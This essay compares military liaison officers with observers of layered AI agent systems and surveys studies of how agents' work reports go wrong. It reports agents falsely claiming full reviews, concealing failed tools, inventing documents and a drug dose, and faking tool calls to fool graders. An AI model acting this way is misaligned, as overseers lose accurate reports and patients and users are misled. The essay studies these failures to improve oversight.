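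An overseer should distinguish between a representative sent by a unit and an observer who answers to the overseer. The representative can correct misunderstandings and explain what the unit can do, but their account still comes from that unit, much like a work report. The observer's account is closer to an independent summary.

The manuals have useful advice for both jobs, particularly on these points:

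- **Selection.** A 1937 textbook from the US Army's staff college asked for tactical knowledge, accuracy, tact, and a desire to help rather than criticize. Officers also had to deliver impartial reports clearly.
- **Access.** The Air Land Sea Application Center recommends letting liaison officers speak face to face with the commander they visit. They also need the confidence of both commanders.
- **Authority.** Liaison officers may make only the decisions that their own commander has authorized. Both headquarters should know these limits, preferably in writing. Moltke's instructions to Hentsch failed this test completely.
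- **Before the tour.** The sending commander has to balance preparing the officer thoroughly against getting them there quickly. The host should explain any restrictions or special requirements early.
- **During the tour.** The officer monitors both commands' operations, coordinates between them, advises the host and helps information reach the right people. They shouldn't commit their own unit to extra tasks, and important orders and information should still go through the normal channels.
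- **After the tour.** Here the older systems are more informative. Joffre's officers reported to him directly on their return, and Montgomery questioned his in detail the same day.

The duty to keep the host informed is clearest in a US Army study from November 1945, which Griffin quotes. A board chaired by Patton recommended that wartime information patrols send their findings directly to higher headquarters, but only after coordinating them with the local commander or a senior staff officer. The board described patrol officers as "servants of the whole command" and didn't want them to advise or interfere with the units they visited. Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied forces in Europe, praised the system but warned that careless use could damage relationships between commanders at different levels.

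### How far the military evidence goes

Griffin concludes that the value of directed telescopes far outweighed their problems and that failures were the exception. His evidence can't show how often directed telescopes worked, because he chose cases partly by what material the staff college had and didn't count successes and failures. The Army office that requested the study had asked how units with such observers compared with units without them, but he answered mostly with examples of famous commanders.

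Those commanders differed from others in many ways. Patton's information patrols may have helped him, but his staff visits, forward headquarters and skill as a general may have helped too. Napoleon used aides in the campaigns he lost as well as those he won. Montgomery was also using liaison officers when his attempt to seize a bridge over the Rhine at Arnhem failed in September 1944. Griffin does not discuss Arnhem, Hentsch or Vietnam, so his positive conclusion leaves out some of the most important evidence against it.

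Many of the favorable judgments also come from people who ran or used these systems. Patton chaired the board that recommended keeping information patrols like his own. Manuals have a similar limitation, because they record what experienced officers thought would work and seldom include measurements of whether it did. None of this evidence has a comparison group, unlike the experiments on hospital visits and Indonesian roads.

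Historical cases are more useful for showing how a practice can succeed or fail than how often it does. One well-documented case is enough to establish that an observer can accidentally become a commander. The following table compares the observers' powers and who learned what they found.

| Observers | Power over the people they visited | Who received their findings |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's aides | Often spoke in the emperor's name | Napoleon |
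| Joffre's liaison officers | Adverse reports could end a commander's career | Joffre |
| Hentsch | Ordered a retreat on disputed authority | Moltke, with his views also passed on to Bülow and Kuhl |
| Montgomery's liaison officers | Could question any commander | Montgomery |
| Phantom's patrols | Almost none | The army, the corps in between and neighboring divisions |

### Three rules for observing layered systems

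An overseer could use a separate model as a directed telescope by having it read one subagent's trace and answer one question. The model should be able to read the trace and the files but not change them or give the subagent new instructions. The harness can enforce these limits, which makes them much firmer than Moltke's spoken instructions to Hentsch.

The limits can still fail if the observer sends messages to the orchestrator. An orchestrator might treat "the refund test may need attention" as an instruction, much as the Sixth Army treated talking points as the supreme command's wishes. It is safer for the observer to send findings to the overseer first and let the overseer decide what the orchestrator should do.

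An observer may sometimes need the power to act, for instance if a subagent starts deleting customer data. The overseer should then write down exactly what the observer can do and when. Letting the observer pause the run when the log shows a deletion command is fairly safe, because someone else can check whether the condition was met. By contrast, permission to redirect the work "if necessary" would repeat the problem at the Marne.

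Direct observation should be selective. Hentsch spent most of September 8 with three armies that weren't in immediate trouble. Herwig thinks Hentsch chose to do this, although the inquiry found that Moltke had told him to visit all five armies. A direct trip could have brought him to the First Army a day earlier, before Bülow decided to retreat. In an AI system, routine reports and automatic checks can point the observer to the right trace, as the status board did with B Company. In the refund case, the useful question was just why the test had failed the first time.

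But when everyone looks at the same conspicuous problem, they can miss others, so the overseer still needs to make some random checks. Reading a busy agent's trace is also better than repeatedly questioning it, because questions fill up its context.

Observers should share their findings with the layer they bypassed. At the Marne, Bülow wrongly took a movement by the First Army to mean that Hentsch had ordered it to retreat. Phantom reduced this kind of confusion by giving the same information to several headquarters at once. If an observer discovers that the payments service carries a fraction of a yen between refunds, it should also report this to the orchestrator, which may otherwise tell the next subagent to ignore the "known flaky test".

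The overseer can receive the observer's original finding, with the relevant lines of the log, before the orchestrator sees it. The orchestrator, as the bypassed layer, can then add missing context or dispute the finding, but it can't block the finding or remove the evidence.

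## Controlled experiments on the reports AI agents write

Researchers can give an AI agent the same job 20 times, record everything it does and compare each work report with the trace. Historical events such as the Battle of the Marne can't be rerun with a different emissary. The experiments measure how often reports are wrong, at least on the jobs that researchers choose.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, by Nolan Smyth and colleagues, introduced a test called OverclaimBench. The researchers gave agents a collection of files to review and asked for a one-page brief that included how the agent had scoped its review. They had planted defects in each collection.

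| Job | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a billing service's security | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them to callers |
| Review an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decide whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission for only the first account |
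| Vet mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup fails but records a success |

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and the largest collection filled only 76% of the commercial models' smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts didn't pressure agents to exaggerate.

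Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three jobs involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

Smyth and colleagues used the tool calls to measure which files had been read. They counted a file as touched if a tool gave the main agent or a subagent at least one line that appeared in no other file, even if that line came from a single search result. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the report from each incomplete review with the list of untouched files.

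| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and left this out (omission) | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files but claimed a full review (overclaiming) | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, even by this lenient standard. A targeted search can be a sensible way to review code, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but the overseer usually couldn't tell when files had been skipped. At most 366 reports could have truthfully claimed a complete review, while 409 claimed one falsely. A claim of complete coverage was therefore true less than half the time, even if every agent that touched all the files made that claim.

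Agents sometimes claimed to have read far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 modules but wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

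Omissions could be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it hadn't opened 85 of them. Compiling a file checks that the computer can process it but doesn't show the model its contents. An overseer who looked only for false statements would have found none.

Models differed in whether they overclaimed or silently left out the gap. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model, but silently left out the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 never left the gap out silently, but falsely claimed full coverage in 59%. Counting both kinds, Opus 5 hid the gap least often and GPT-5.6-luna most often, at 96%. The combined figure is more reliable than the split between overclaims and omissions, because when the researchers had the judging model classify each report eight times, most of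 the inconsistencies were over which of the two a report was.

### What the false claims concealed

Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues recorded which lines revealed each planted defect. They also checked that a model looking only at the relevant files would report the defect, and that it wouldn't if they removed the defect. In the main experiment, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all of the recorded lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

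Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file and 42.0% for agents that didn't mention the files they had left unread. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. So overclaiming doesn't make an agent miss defects, and the 1.8 ratio between the rates for agents that overclaimed and agents that touched every file doesn't measure its effect. Unread files lead to missed defects, and the false claim removes the overseer's reason to look for those defects.

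Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Some agents read a defect but didn't report it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof to check, some runs approved it after restating the faulty step in corrected form. These runs also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

An overseer could not detect this kind of failure from a tool log, which would show only that the agent had opened the proof. To find the error, someone would have to compare the agent's description with the proof.

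### What happened when agents had to delegate

The delegation experiment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* bears most directly on layered systems. Six models each did the same five jobs 20 times under each of two conditions, for 1,200 runs in total. Agents in one condition were told to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine their findings, while agents in the other were told to do everything themselves, and all of them complied.

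Delegation improved the reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%. Agents that delegated reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9% for agents working alone. But when reviews remained incomplete, the agents almost never disclosed this in their reports. The table gives the number of incomplete reviews out of 100 runs per model and condition.

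| Model | Incomplete, working alone | Gap hidden | Incomplete, delegating | Gap hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 61% | 57 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 75% | 6 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 65% | 22 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 | 95% | 22 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 | 93% | 64 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 | 96% | 24 | 100% |

For the three Claude models together, the share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap rose from 65% to 88%, a statistically significant increase. For the GPT models, the share was already 95% and rose to 98%, and delegation didn't significantly reduce it for any of them. The more capable models didn't hide gaps less often in either family.

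On this evidence, an overseer should still prefer delegation for reviews. Delegation left fewer reviews incomplete, which lowered the share of all runs with a hidden gap from 46% to 31%. However, the overseer also gets far fewer warnings, because delegating agents admitted a gap only 12 times, compared with 66 times for agents working alone. With delegation, explicit overclaims in the reports fell from 207 to 98, while omissions rose from 69 to 85.

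The percentages come from different sets of reviews, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. The reviews that remained incomplete probably had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook. The percentages therefore do not establish that delegating made the orchestrators less honest.

The orchestrator may also not have known about the gap. Smyth and colleagues pooled the files that the orchestrator and its subagents read, and their results don't show what the subagents told the orchestrator. A subagent might have skipped 20 files and reported that it was finished, or it might have disclosed the gap and the orchestrator left it out. To find out, researchers would have to compare each subagent's closing message with its own trace. The first explanation is plausible because, according to Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, the model "can relay claims from subagents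 to users without verifying them".

In one of the better runs, Claude Fable 5 gave part of the infrastructure review to a subagent and then checked the subagent's major findings, including the disabled fraud alarm. Such checks can catch false findings, but they don't show whether the subagent skipped any files. To find skipped files, the orchestrator would need to compare the list of assigned files with the subagent's tool log.

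These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. Twenty repetitions make each job's rate more precise, but there are only five jobs, all of them reviews. Agents may also behave differently if they recognize a test. The researchers kept the prompts neutral to reduce this risk, but they can't rule it out.

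### When the agent can't do the job

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models as agents on 200 tasks that couldn't be completed as asked, in areas such as medicine, law and economics. They counted a failure as concealed if the agent's report presented the task as a success when its actions showed otherwise. An agent that guessed or invented something counted as honest if it said so. The researchers call concealment "upward deception", but their definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

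| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | That it hadn't read the file | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | That the answer wasn't in the file | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | That it had used the other file | 54% | 3–90% |
| There was no download tool | That the download had failed | 72% | 30–98% |
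| The requested document didn't exist online | That it hadn't found the document | about 60% | 0–83% |

In one run, an agent searched for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and its own program printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

In the most serious cases, agents invented documents. They wrote the missing document themselves and saved it as if it were genuine in 22% of tasks when they had no download tool, and in about 45% when the document didn't exist. An overseer who looked in the folder would find a file with the right name and relevant contents. The state of the environment is usually the best record to check, but here the tool log is better because it shows that the agent wrote the file instead of downloading it.

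Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the models that concealed failures most. Many tasks required an answer in a strict format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement, the concealment rate fell from 88–95% to 48–73%, depending on the model. A strict format can leave an agent nowhere to record a failure. An orchestrator that requires a strict format from its subagents should probably include a "could not complete" option, although the researchers didn't test this.

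Explicitly telling agents not to guess and to report any problems also reduced concealment, from 64–83% to 25–50%. Stojanovska and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they told subagents to report failures, but they measured whether the final answer was right. An agent can report that a website blocked it and still have no answer.

The models in this study are now old, and GPT-5 judged all the reports, including its own. The wide ranges in the table are another reason not to apply the averages to a current system. Even one model's rate depends heavily on the obstacle. Llama 3.1 used the decoy file without disclosing it in only 3% of tasks, but it hid failed downloads in 98%.

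Pressure may also make agents more likely to deceive their supervisors. In *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model work through 14 consulting tasks while another supervised it. They added events of varying severity, such as missing survey data, and a third model checked the complete history for deception. Deception varied greatly among the 11 models tested and became more common as the pressure rose. The supervising model's trust was lower where there was more deception, but that doesn't prove it detected the deception, because poor work could both lower trust and give the agent more to hide.

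### Claims of success and admissions of failure

The overseer of an unreliable reporter needs to know which statements to doubt, and Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *AgentSWE*. They asked coding agents, which they call builders, to create, extend or improve other agents according to a written requirement. They audited 61 final reports from the creation and improvement tasks, counting a report as contradicted only if the builder's own actions, files or test feedback showed it was false.

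| Final report | Reports | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If both kinds of report were equally reliable, all nine contradictions would fall among the completion claims only about 1.6% of the time. That calculation treats the reports as independent, which isn't quite right because the same five models wrote them. With only 21 admissions, their true error rate could also easily be 10%. Still, the result supports the earlier suggestion, drawn from Townsend's model of audits, that a coding agent's claim that tests pass deserves more scrutiny than its admission that it couldn't finish.

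The nine contradicted reports were wrong in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 described its research agent as complete, with all citations resolving, one round after feedback that no citations matched. GPT-5.5 described improvements from the fourth round, but the version selected for delivery came from the third and didn't include them. Because GPT-5.5 had made those improvements, an overseer could confirm its report from the trace and still be wrong about what was delivered.

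Nine in 61 is a much lower rate than in OverclaimBench, but the audits counted different things. Wang and colleagues didn't count omissions, and they didn't count a report as false merely because the delivered agent later failed, which happened often. Eleven creation runs finished development with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the test cases the builder could see, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on new cases. A builder could therefore report accurately that its tests passed and still tell the customer almost nothing about whether the product worked.

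The delivered agents had the same problem. In 13 of the 33 extension runs that delivered anything, the new agent reported results that its own logs or files contradicted. One described a change as applied exactly once, but the record showed that it had never applied the change locally. An overseer who relies on an agent that another agent built therefore has reason to doubt both agents' reports.

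### Passing information from agent to agent

Williamson's model of a hierarchy assumes that each layer loses a fixed share of what it receives. For AI agents that copy facts, that share can be close to zero. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote briefs containing 12 facts each, such as who owned a task and when it was due. One agent rewrote the brief for the next, six times in a row, with instructions to pass on the whole handoff. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a capable model, at least 97% of the facts survived in each of the five message formats. When the instructions also said to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, all the facts survived.

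A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, preserved only 61% to 82% of the facts, an average loss of 3% to 8% per handoff. When it had to use a fixed set of labeled fields, it lost 20% of the facts in the first rewrite and less than 5 percentage points over the next five. Looking at the last message in the chain wouldn't reveal that most of the loss happened in the first rewrite.

Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. The wrong name was still present at the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. Even a careful agent would have passed it on, because nothing else in the brief could have revealed the mistake. The error didn't noticeably damage the other facts. A chain of accurate agents therefore tends to pass on whatever it receives, including a false claim from the first subagent.

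Orchestrators seldom just copy findings, though. They combine, shorten and interpret them. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. Each game lasted eight attempts, and the layout changed every time, so only knowledge of the rules helped on the next attempt. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 5.

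In the basic chain, each agent received a note of at most 300 characters from the agent before it, played once and wrote a new note for the next agent. Each game's designer had stated all its rules within 300 characters, so the limit wasn't too tight. Liu compared this chain with three other arrangements. The scores below are for GPT-6.1-sol in the ten games where the basic chain scored furthest below a single agent.

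| What the agent making the next attempt had | What the writer of the note could read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had made all the attempts itself, so changing agents made no difference. Shortening the record to a note caused some of the loss, but most of it came from writing each summary from the previous one. Liu chose these ten games for their large losses, so they exaggerate the effect. Over all 56 games, the basic chain scored 3.77, a chain with notes written from the full record scored 4.16, and a single agent with its own memory scored 4.41. All six models Liu tested did worse in the basic chain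 than alone.

The notes didn't lose information the way Williamson's arithmetic suggests. When a rule was correct in one of GPT-6.1-sol's notes, it was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. The share of rules stated correctly rose from 30% to 50% over the first five attempts and then stopped rising. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Liu explains that some rules become clear only when an agent compares several attempts. An agent that hasn't yet identified why a detail matters leaves it out, so the next agent can't compare it with its own experience.

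The refund test shows how this could happen in ordinary work. The test failed when it ran after other refund tests and passed when it ran alone, which suggests that something carries over between refunds. Once a subagent has summarized these results as "flaky", a later agent that sees a similar failure can't connect the two.

Asking for a better note didn't solve the problem. In the same ten games, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.57 when Liu told it to record what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. Raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters worked much better and brought the score to 3.83, probably because the notes then had room for unexplained observations. Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The games are artificial, and the agents worked one after another instead of reporting to an orchestrator, so the benefit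 may be much larger or smaller in a real layered system.

Information can also get lost when several agents have different parts of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups using Mythos 5, a Claude model with restricted access, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

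The agents in these groups were equals, and an orchestrator could do better by asking each subagent for anything that only it had seen. But the experiment suggests a danger in summaries that emphasize agreement. If three subagents find nothing wrong and the fourth finds a failed refund, the failed refund may be the only finding that matters.

Anthropic also tested whether an agent could cope with an unreliable source. The agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict a true one, but nobody told the agent to look for contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. When an orchestrator gives each subagent separate files, their reports have no such overlap. Giving two subagents some of the same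 files would let the orchestrator notice contradictions, but would duplicate some work.

### Does training cause false reports?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding attempts that score well. If the grader sees only the final report, it can't distinguish a complete review from a convincing account of one. This hardly matters on an easy task, because the agent can do the work and report it truthfully. On a long, tedious task, claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it. An agent that reports skipping 20 files may score lower than one that says it read everything.

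The researchers describe two ways this could happen, each with a different remedy. In one, the grader rewarded false reports during training, so developers need a grader that can check the trace. In the other, the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training then never taught the model to prefer finishing the work over claiming to have finished it, and the difference appeared only on harder jobs, so developers need to include tasks that agents can't or won't complete.

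The most direct evidence concerns o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This is a company's diagnosis of its own model rather than a controlled comparison, but OpenAI has information about o3's training that outsiders lack.

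The later results fit that account fairly well but suggest that the remedy was too narrow. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 never concealed that a requested document didn't exist, and when it wrote a substitute, it always labeled the file as synthetic. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's training against deception. But the same model concealed a broken reading tool in 63% of tasks and a failed download in 73%. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models hid the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

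Smyth and colleagues also cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2026), which suggests that this kind of training can make models increasingly sensitive to what they believe graders reward. The models sometimes favored completing a task over being honest. These findings are consistent with the proposed cause, but they don't establish that training leads to false claims about unread files.

There are other possible causes. Guo and colleagues point out that a failed tool call often appears as a short line of text with no instruction on how to respond, so an agent may treat it as a minor glitch. An agent that has opened 175 files may also have no reliable count of what remains. Losing count could explain some of the smaller gaps, but it doesn't explain well why an agent that opened one proof claimed 240. In a layered system, an orchestrator with no tendency to exaggerate may still repeat a subagent's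 mistake.

Smyth and colleagues say testing the cause was beyond the scope of their work. A suitable experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy's grader would see only the final report, and the other's would also check the report against the trace. If the first copy overclaimed more on new jobs, that would be good evidence that the grader's limited view caused the overclaiming. Adding impossible tasks to the training of half the copies would help test the second explanation.

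But letting graders read traces gives agents a reason to alter them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Graders and overseers who rely on tool logs therefore need the harness to store them where the agents can't write.

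## Observations of AI agents' reports in everyday use

OverclaimBench probably overstates how often agents' reports are wrong in ordinary work. To measure the rate in real use, Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. The sessions come from developers who work on public repositories and chose to let a logging tool record their conversations with agents, including the agents' commands and the results.

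The researchers picked 500 sessions at random, leaving out any they had used to develop their methods, and took one work report from each session that had one. Of these 467 reports, 435 were clearly within the study's scope. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. They didn't judge a claim unfaithful just because it hadn't been tested.

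| Unfaithful claims found | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 273 | 62.8% |
| One | 62 | 14.3% |
| Two | 43 | 9.9% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.1% |

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. With a sample this size, chance could move that figure by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction.

Unfaithful claims tended to occur together. Of the 162 reports with a problem, 100 had more than one. Yang and colleagues later tested software on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and their results imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims account for at most 148 of those, so at least 336, or about 70%, came from the small group with three or more. Longer reports contain more claims, which probably explains some of this. Even so, an overseer who finds one unsupported claim in a report has good reason to check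 the others.

The 37% measures unfaithful reporting, not bad work. In one report, a count was wrong but the comparison it belonged to was still usable. But the figure may understate the problem in these sessions. The researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful if the records were too thin to settle it, and they judged only the claims a report made, so a report that didn't mention a gap could pass. Sessions that developers abandoned may also have left no log. Nobody knows whether the rate is similar inside companies, which have different tools and release procedures.

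### What users' complaints can reveal

An overseer who doesn't read traces may learn that a report was wrong only when something fails. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for the resulting complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from developers who had published their chat histories with another tool.

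A language model read each session and extracted episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass rejected nearly half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Typically, an agent announced that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. The categories overlap, and in more than a quarter of the self-reporting episodes the agent had also broken an instruction, for example by missing a requirement and then reporting that it had met it.

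The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it can rise even when false reports become less common. Suppose developers complain 100 times a month, and 20 of those complaints are about false reports. If agents get better at following instructions, the total might fall to 60, with 15 about false reports. The share would then rise from 20% to 25%, even though complaints about false reports fell.

Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message, while the share involving false reports grew. When they analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth wasn't statistically significant in either group. Command-line sessions had a higher share of false reports (27%, compared with 20% in editors) and mostly came late in the period, so the shift toward them may explain part of the increase.

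Complaints provide evidence that may be missing from a trace, because the developer has often looked at the real product. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported changing code to fix a display error. The developer rebuilt the program, tried it on new data and found it still broken. This direct observation gave the agent a specific failure to investigate.

But people can complain only about what they notice. A developer notices a dead button within a minute but may never discover that an agent skipped 20 files. Developers also fix small errors themselves without telling the agent.

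A rough comparison suggests that most people miss, or let pass, many of the false claims. Yang and colleagues started their study of challenged claims with 1,221 complaints that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. At most, if each complaint came from a different session, about 21% of SWE-chat's sessions would contain one. In the random sample, checking one report per session turned up an unfaithful claim 37% of the time, and a session can contain several reports. The extraction missed some complaints, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a team that judges its agents' reports by counting complaints will probably underestimate how often those reports are false.

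Complaints are also an unreliable measure of how often agents correct themselves. Agents fixed the problem without being pushed in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. But if an agent caught its own mistake before anyone objected, there was usually no complaint for the researchers to study.

In about 90% of episodes, the problem required extra effort from developers and reduced their trust, but didn't damage the system. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents were safe, since developers were following the work closely enough to object. An overseer who sees only the orchestrator's final report would have fewer chances to object.

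### The claims that agents took back

Yang and colleagues used the 1,221 complaints to collect 395 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after being challenged. They could classify 339 of these claims. This set is different from the random sample of 435 reports, and it can't show how common false claims are because it includes only claims that were noticed, challenged, admitted and documented.

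| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to expect all the results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder contained ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent claimed that a program never prints its closing message in a trial run, and the user produced a trial run that printed it |
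| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was already part of a proposed change, which the project had accepted an hour before the fix existed |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fit two categories. Two researchers classified the claims independently and agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.757 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

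Overstated success probably dominates partly because it is easy to notice. Users can see that a promised feature doesn't work, but they may never learn that an agent's explanation of an earlier failure was wrong. The 69.3% therefore describes challenged claims, not the 162 unfaithful reports in the random sample.

The 235 overstatements took several forms. In 110 claims, the agent had left out a required part of the work. In 71, the product failed under a condition that the agent had said the product would handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For instance, one agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program and measured a startup time of 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

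A doubt can disappear between layers, as it did in one faulty explanation of why an app played no sound. The agent investigating the problem had delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component *might* not be receiving any audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that this component's output carried no audio. Nothing in the records had isolated the component as the cause, and later diagnostics didn't either. This is another case of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption.

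### True details that support false conclusions

The agents in these cases had usually edited real files and run real tests, but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Two of Yang and colleagues' cases show how this happens.

The first involved a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a software project. The changes came from the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project's repository.

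1. The agent merged the changes, and 225 tests passed.
2. It uploaded the result to a new branch of the project's main repository and reported "Done."
3. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
4. The agent checked which branch the pull request was tracking and uploaded the work again under that name. The pull request didn't change.
5. It then discovered that it had been uploading to the main repository instead of the contributor's fork.
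6. It uploaded the work to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now contained it and was ready to merge.

The 225 tests did pass, but they would have passed wherever the agent had uploaded the code, so they were no evidence that the work had reached the right place. An overseer who checked the test result in the tool log would have found it correct and might have trusted the report more. Looking at the pull request was quicker and revealed the problem.

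In the second case, the misleading detail came from a live service:

1. The agent uploaded a fix for software that was running in production, meaning that real users depended on it.
2. The deployment system returned a healthy result.
3. The agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy".
4. The healthy result named an older version of the code.
5. Later checks found that the old process was still running and that the new build hadn't started.

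Here the tool log did contain the information needed, but a reader had to compare two version identifiers to see it. Someone who only checked that the log showed a healthy result would have approved the report. If the fix had been for a security hole, the team could have believed it was closed while it was still open.

The refund test in the payments service has the same structure. It would have passed when run alone whether it was flaky or the service was carrying fractions of a yen from one refund to the next, so the rerun couldn't distinguish the harmless explanation from the serious one.

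Confirming a report's supporting detail does not help the overseer verify its conclusion if the detail would look the same even if the conclusion were false. The overseer needs a record that would look different, such as the pull request itself or the version number of the running service.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could make this easier by stating which version they checked, under what conditions, what record supports the claim and what remains unverified. For the plugin, an accurate report would still have given the 19-millisecond result, but would have said that it was measured with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tested startup in the real program. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

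### The cost of putting a claim right

Yang and colleagues also traced 286 cases in which users challenged a claim, from the disputed report to the last activity that dealt with the problem.

| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.2 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded agent time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |

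The means are well above the medians because a few cases took much longer than the rest. In a typical case, the user sent three messages and the agent worked for five to six minutes.

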